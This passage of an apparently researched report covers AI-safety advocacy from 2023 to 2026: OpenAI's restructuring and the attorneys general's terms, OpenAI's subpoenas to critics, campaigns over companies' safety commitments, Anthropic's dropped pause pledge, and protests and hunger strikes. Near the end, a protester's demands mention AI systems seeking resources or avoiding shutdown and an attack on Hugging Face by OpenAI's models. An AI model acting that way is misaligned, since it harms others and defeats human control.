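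Twelve former employees filed a brief in the case that April, arguing that OpenAI could not give up nonprofit control without violating its mission. Several had joined partly because of the nonprofit structure, which OpenAI had advertised to recruits. Encode, the youth-founded group that later sponsored SB 53, had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Both briefs contained good legal arguments, but they put safety advocates on the same side as Musk, a billionaire rival of OpenAI, and the company soon used that against them.

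### The letters of April 2025

Other critics went to the attorneys general instead. On April 9 more than 50 organisations, many of them Californian charities, petitioned California's Rob Bonta. They valued OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion and asked him to stop the conversion until those assets were back in nonprofit hands, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

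The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025), dated April 17 and addressed to Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, focused more on control than money. It argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a leading AI company, because the nonprofit could not buy comparable influence elsewhere. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

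In response to OpenAI's argument about competition, the signers said that OpenAI's legal purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, did not require it to build AGI itself. They argued that if OpenAI claimed the world would be safer with it in the lead, its best evidence was the duty to the public that it now wanted to drop. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the structure kept the company focused on its mission, and the signers wanted the two attorneys general to ask him what had changed. The signers also asked them to stop the restructuring and ensure that the nonprofit's board had its own staff, budget and information.

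Ten former OpenAI employees signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. So did Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and had criticized the pause letter two years earlier. The signers could agree that a charity should keep its promises even if they disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI.

### OpenAI changes the plan

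On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

The open letters came late in this process. Jennings had begun her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news reports of the plan, and by January Bonta's office was asking how OpenAI would transfer its charitable assets (The Markup, 2025). OpenAI may also have wanted to make a hostile takeover by Musk harder. The Financial Times had reported in February that it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would have had that effect. The letters probably strengthened the officials' position more than they directly changed OpenAI's mind.

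The campaigners were only partly satisfied. Their follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), explained that the power to elect a PBC's directors is much weaker than the power to run a company. A director elected by the nonprofit would still have a legal duty to weigh profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired that director for choosing profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The campaigners therefore wanted the PBC's founding document to put the mission first, and they wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit or another independent means of enforcement. The new plan also openly abolished the caps on investors' profits.

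In June, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the "OpenAI Files", an online archive of evidence about the company's leadership, safety practices and conflicts of interest. The archive came too late to affect the May decision, but the campaigners later used it to question whether some of the directors OpenAI called independent really were.

### The terms of October 2025

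Both attorneys general agreed in late October not to oppose a revised restructuring, which OpenAI completed on October 28. In return, they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

The most important terms for safety concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee remains part of the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. When the committee or the company's board considers safety and security, its members must consider only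 the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI also has to give the attorneys general regular access. Senior executives must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give his office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense.

The table compares OpenAI's first plan with the result, using the campaigners' analysis and the text of the California agreement.

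| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | None beyond its shares | Appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Majority of independent directors | Not promised | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
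| Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | Not mentioned | The company must publish the Charter and use its principles |
| Cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Abolished |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | About $130 billion, or 26 percent, with a right to more shares |

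The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still worse for the mission than the structure it replaced. They regretted that the company may put profit first in other decisions, such as what to lobby for. They also worried that the nonprofit's right to extra shares gives the people who can halt a release a reason to prefer speed, because the nonprofit receives those shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Charter's promise to assist a rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

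The overlap between the two boards is a more basic weakness. At the time of the deal, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to add a second director who serves only on its board within a year, and required annual training on the directors' conflicting duties. Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board in September 2026 added someone with safety expertise and no vote at the company, which the campaigners had requested. But a part-time committee still has to judge the work of thousands of employees. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways for the company to end up in charge.

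### Subpoenas to the critics

While the attorneys general were still deciding, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to organisations that had criticised the company. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers had helped write the "Not For Private Gain" letters.

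OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked about any role Musk had played in founding Encode and about communications with him or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #15*. It also demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which California's legislature was then debating. Calvin waited to speak publicly until Newsom had signed the bill because he did not want the quarrel to distract from it.

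Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his door in Oklahoma. OpenAI wanted his documents about its governance and investors. He said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that if the company had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said no.

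Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said that Encode had supported Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Encode refused to hand over any documents and replied that Musk did not fund it. OpenAI had not responded by October.

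OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who was trying to damage the company and had once funded the Future of Life Institute. Encode had also filed a brief in his case. But Encode's work on a state transparency bill had no obvious bearing on whether Altman had broken a promise to Musk in the 2010s, and OpenAI could have asked for much less if it only wanted to trace Musk's money. The recipients included the main organisers of the appeals to the attorneys general, so OpenAI could also have learned from the subpoenas whom its opponents were talking to.

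The demands were expensive for small groups even if they produced nothing. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge, recipients and legal experts described a costly campaign of intimidation. Johnston suspected that the subpoena had made the Midas Project uninsurable, and a lack of insurance could silence a small organisation more effectively than a threat. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to TechCrunch that month only anonymously, because they feared retaliation. There is less evidence that donors withdrew.

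OpenAI's own staff objected too. Goldman reported that Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but thought OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He kept his job, and OpenAI made him its chief futurist when it disbanded his team in early 2026. The company had apologised for its exit agreements in 2024 but did not apologise for the subpoenas, perhaps because the subpoenas hurt outsiders whom it did not need to recruit.

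The subpoenas did not silence critics in the most visible cases, though groups that decided to keep quiet would be much harder to find. Calvin's account spread widely, and he signed the campaigners' November statement on the restructuring. Qureshi reports that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, has since argued that the industry's tactics are backfiring and that each law her group helps to pass gives it more power to pass the next.

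### The Musk trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come with no conditions, that he had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to harm a competitor (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

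On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Neither she nor the jurors decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

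The verdict left the restructuring in place and removed the most immediate threat to it. Safety advocates gained little from the case apart from the sworn testimony about Altman's honesty. Musk's takeover bid may have helped the nonprofit more than his lawsuit did, because an offer of $97.4 billion made a stake of about $30 billion look far too small.

### Why the attorneys general succeeded

OpenAI could ignore an open letter, but it could not easily close the deal if either attorney general went to court to stop it. Some of the investors' money depended on the restructuring, so even a long delay would have been costly. Bonta and Jennings could withhold their consent until the terms improved, without having to prove that OpenAI was dangerous. Bonta eventually promised, in a statement to Fortune (2025), to "not be in court opposing" the plan.

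They could also learn more about the transaction than the campaigners, who had to guess at much of it from press reports. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it.

The letters still contributed something to the final terms. In April the campaigners had asked for a majority-independent board and a continued commitment to the Charter, and the terms include both. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Jennings's office might have asked for that commitment anyway, but the campaigners had given both attorneys general a detailed list of what OpenAI had promised and when.

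The officials' legal authority also limited what they could demand. They were enforcing charity law, which let them protect OpenAI's existing mission but gave them no general power to set safety standards, and no power over Anthropic or Google through this case. Bonta also had other interests, and the first promise in his agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. The two officials lost much of their bargaining power once the deal closed. If OpenAI breaks the terms now, Bonta or Jennings will have to detect the violation and win in court.

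## Campaigns over published safety promises, 2025 to 2026

Two attorneys general can take OpenAI to court over the terms it accepted in October 2025, but no official enforces most of the safety promises AI companies have made. Since 2025, campaigners have tried to enforce those promises themselves by comparing companies' published commitments with their later conduct and publicising any breaches they can document. They can do this without inside information, and they only have to argue that a company should keep its word, not that AI might cause human extinction.

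### The Seoul commitments

The most useful promises for this purpose were made at an international summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds above which it would treat risks as intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

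The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

The agreement let each company set its own thresholds and withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. No regulator would check whether the companies complied. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said that governments would "obviously" have to add regulation.

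### Trackers and scorecards

Campaigners soon began tracking and scoring companies' safety work. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI later subpoenaed, ran a tracker of which signatories had published the frameworks they promised. AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a more academic effort, assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave reasons for all 780 scores.

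The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The table shows the overall grades and two of the six subject grades from the institute's summary. "Information sharing" covers what a company discloses, and "existential safety" covers how it prepares for AI that people might lose control of.

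| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

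The grades are informed opinions, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The panel was not neutral either. It included Stuart Russell, who signed the institute's 2023 pause letter, and Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode had fought OpenAI over its restructuring. Still, every company scored at least as well on disclosure as on existential safety, and the leading companies scored much better on disclosure. Campaigns over individual promises have followed the same pattern.

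### Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as beating rival models by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about the model's safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's promises at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul. A spokesperson had told them on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming".

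On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation, saying that the release was "experimental" and that the card would come with the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

Google published the card on April 16, after 22 days, and did not mention outside testers in it. On April 28 it added a 17-page document, in which it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

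The protest group PauseAI took up the case. On June 30 it held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London offices, where members staged a mock trial. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that one protester had flown in from Philadelphia to warn that AI would kill everyone. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI acknowledged its larger goal of a moratorium but asked Google only to "honour the promises they’ve already made".

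Politicians could support that without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI volunteers emailed their representatives, and on August 29 the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne. The number has since risen to 63, from more than ten parties, according to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

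Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said that its testers had included the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model, and admitted that it had given the institute access only after the model's release. The campaign had therefore obtained an answer that Google withheld from reporters in April. The answer was awkward for Google because the institute's tests began too late to affect the decision to release the model.

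### Whether Google broke its word

Some safety advocates disliked the campaign. They pointed out that Google had promised to publish reports but had never said when, so a late report might not break any commitment. They also worried that a launch-day deadline would make staff rush their evaluations, and that much of the danger comes from models companies use internally before release.

The first objection is right about the text, though most people would assume that a company promising a safety report means to publish it before millions of people use the product. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and broke outright its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The campaigners' case was stronger on the second promise, which is hard to reconcile with Google's refusal to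 tell a journalist whether a government had tested the model.

Google was not the worst offender. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby.

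Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card on the day of its launch in November 2025. It also announced that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access, and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors. The parliamentarians had asked about these things, so the campaign probably had some influence. But EU rules on general-purpose models had taken effect in August, and SB 53 was due to apply in January, so Google would soon have had to publish on time anyway.

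### Grok 4 and criticism from rival researchers

xAI had a poor record on its promises before it released Grok 4. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card on July 9, 2025, one day after its Grok chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts on X. Researchers at competing companies normally avoid attacking each other's products, but several criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models and documented the results.

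Both men worked for companies that would benefit if customers distrusted Grok, and Barak acknowledged this conflict of interest. But they knew what a competent safety team could do in the time available, and xAI recruits from the small group of researchers they belong to. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to check.

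xAI eventually published a model card dated August 20, six weeks after the release, along with the overdue framework. (TIME still reported on August 29 that there was no safety report.) The card covered the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, its honesty, and its knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. In November xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 on the day of its launch.

Despite these documents, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered xAI's grade to F in July 2026. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a release decision. Criticism had led xAI to write the documents, but there was little sign that the company made decisions any differently.

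### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise of any frontier company. In September 2023, it wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In October 2024, it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

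On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new version includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A promise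 to pause would matter most in that situation, which Anthropic thinks is likely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected capability thresholds to give clear warnings, but they were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently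 not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An executive asked what sense it made to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who took significant responsibility for the change, makes this point but concedes that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

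The critics replied that a commitment is only useful if companies keep it when doing so becomes difficult. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a "moving goalpost" and advised Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

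Anthropic's argument has some force, because if it had stopped alone, its competitors would probably have carried on and it would have had less influence over them. But Anthropic could have foreseen this competition just as easily in 2023, when the promise helped its reputation. It also wrote that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while careless ones continued, had "not yet arisen". Withdrawing the promise in advance was more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but now nobody will find out whether a leading company could have pushed governments to act by stopping and publishing its reasons.

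### Whether any campaign affected Anthropic's decision

There is no sign that pressure from campaigners contributed to the change. The rewrite was also well under way before Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum over military use, though some people suspected a connection because Anthropic announced the change the same day. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal from the new system that the company had set by February 19.

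Criticism afterwards achieved little. In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. According to Anthropic (2026), this had always been true, and the clarification did not significantly change the policy. By July, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when no condition required it. This is a statement of attitude, and campaigners could never show that Anthropic had not strongly considered pausing. The July version was still in force on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

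Anthropic paused the release of its next model in late November but did not restore the pledge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as coming amid mounting criticism from the safety community.

### What this kind of campaign can enforce

Campaigners have had the most success with promises to publish something. Anyone can check whether and when a document was published, and a company that has already run the tests can write them up with little extra work. Google and xAI both acted within months. Even with these promises, it helps if the company cares about its reputation. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute was still asking both for a full one in July 2026. That is a clearer breach than Google's, but it attracted no comparable campaign.

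A promise to stop is much harder to enforce. The company runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the policy before one does. Stopping might cost billions of dollars, while changing the policy might bring only a few bad headlines. By the time outsiders could prove that a company should have paused, it might have finished training the model.

These campaigns may also lead companies to promise less. PauseAI could accuse Google of breaking a commitment only because Google had signed one, so a company can avoid such accusations by making no commitments. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model shows how a company can also escape a promise by reading it narrowly. The law may strengthen the incentive to promise less. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that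 OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Because of that dispute, lawyers will probably advise other companies to write vaguer frameworks.

But there is little evidence that campaigns have already had this effect. Anthropic blamed its retreat on competitors, politics and unreliable tests, none of which campaigners created. Scorecards also partly correct the incentive, because a company can lose marks for promising nothing. DeepSeek was not among the original signatories in Seoul, but the index's reviewers still gave it an F.

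## Street protests, blockades and hunger strikes, 2023 to 2026

Most street protesters have wanted AI companies to stop building more powerful models. PauseAI made a much smaller demand when it protested outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, asking only for the safety reports that Google had promised. The crowds have been small, and the companies have rarely responded.

### The groups and their rules

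Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group took its demand for a pause from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of that March. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes PauseAI as a network of local organisations. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the American one, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British one. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

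Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI practises nonviolent civil disobedience, usually by blocking a door and waiting for the police. It wants a complete stop to AGI development and treats many other safety advocates as opponents. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer.

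Stop the AI Race organises marches. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who helps run it, wants the companies' chief executives to commit publicly to a pause. By the autumn of 2026, protesters from several groups were also calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. This sounds narrower than a pause, because a company could keep improving its models as long as people did the research. A ban would have to specify how much help from AI was too much, though, because Anthropic had said in June that Claude could already run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher.

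### Meta, OpenAI and the first trial

On September 29, 2023, Elmore and about two dozen others protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against its practice of publishing model weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". Meta continued the practice and published the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024.

Stop AI was more disruptive. On February 22, 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*.

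One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm, and subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify. Allowing this would have turned a trespassing case into a public hearing on whether OpenAI was endangering everyone. But the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, and in 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences.

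Kaufmyn had said she was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the message. On the first morning of the trial, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, as the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday.

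### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for development of the technology to stop, but Amodei never replied. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, then ended the strike because, as he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

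Trazzi, inspired by Reichstadter, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He asked for less than Reichstadter did, wanting Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". A close colleague passed his letter to Hassabis, according to Trazzi, but UnHerd reports that neither company responded to the strikes.

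Both men got press coverage on two continents. Trazzi thought a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore, and he was right that a fast attracts more reporters. Some effective altruists objected that the strikers were harming themselves and encouraging others to do the same, mainly to reach people who already agreed with them. Others thought this objection dismissed the tactic too quickly.

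Trazzi cited Gandhi, but the British authorities held Gandhi prisoner during some of his fasts and would have taken the blame if he had died. Amodei and Hassabis were not responsible for the strikers in that way and could wait for the hunger strikes to end.

### The marches of 2026

On February 28, 2026, a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have offices. In March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco to demand that Amodei commit to a pause. Futurism put the turnout at nearly 200. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the speakers, put it at about 150 and described the demand differently, as a call for chief executives to say that they wanted to stop and would do so if governments could solve the coordination problem. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*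 (Hunter, 2026) reported that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11. No company agreed to pause in response.

These crowds were very small for a cause with wide public sympathy. In an NBC News poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, voters' net opinion of AI was lower than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Elmore has said that the people who understand AI safety best "tend to not like protesting". The speaker at the march in March noticed that almost everyone there knew someone else who was going, despite all the leaflets. Afterwards, about 50 of the marchers went to Dolores Park, where hundreds of people unconnected to the protest were spending the afternoon.

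In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that tried to reach a wider public. On October 20 it organised "Freeze AI Now" walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses. Participants wanted AI development frozen until Congress and the public could set limits. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

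Signs like that worry some safety advocates. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who understand the problem poorly, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, thinks experts underestimate the public. Irreplaceable's approach fits what most people already worry about, but it could win laws on water and jobs that do nothing about loss of control.

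### Anthropic's stock-market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, and some called for Anthropic and its rivals to ban recursive self-improvement, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

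Around noon, dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway of Anthropic's headquarters. Private security guards failed to persuade them to leave, and the police arrested four people at about 2:30, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) identified Reichstadter as one of the four. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety research group Palisade Research, said governments should now forbid companies to develop technology that the companies themselves call dangerous.

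In New York, police arrested at least four people who had tried to block the Nasdaq building. The organisers there, a group called Stop Funding Billionaires, feared instead that pension funds would end up holding overpriced AI shares (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*). Some of the protesters also objected to the US military's use of Claude.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, but technology shares were falling throughout that month, and nothing suggests that investors were reacting to the protests.

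### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days later, on November 23, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives the full list.

Anthropic could meet two of the conditions by itself. It could put a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The notice would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and describe how long researchers have discussed extinction and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Or Anthropic could halt all AI research, development and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying a treaty to halt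 AI development or by using executive powers, in California or nationally, to stop recursive self-improvement.

The other four conditions would let Callender end the strike without a concession from anyone. He would stop if he found a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. He would also stop if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set.

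The warning notice is the most interesting demand because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity. Callender was in effect asking it to tell its customers too. A notice would cost the company far less money than a pause, though few companies would want that warning on their products.

He said in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) that it would be bad press for the company if he had to fast for 40 days or more. The health limits weaken that threat, since they suggest that Anthropic can wait until he reaches them, but more importantly, they make him less likely to die.

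A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately answer Gizmodo's request for comment, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development on the eighth day of the strike, but he had been making that case since September. Callender was on his tenth day on December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic gave in.

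### Threats and violence

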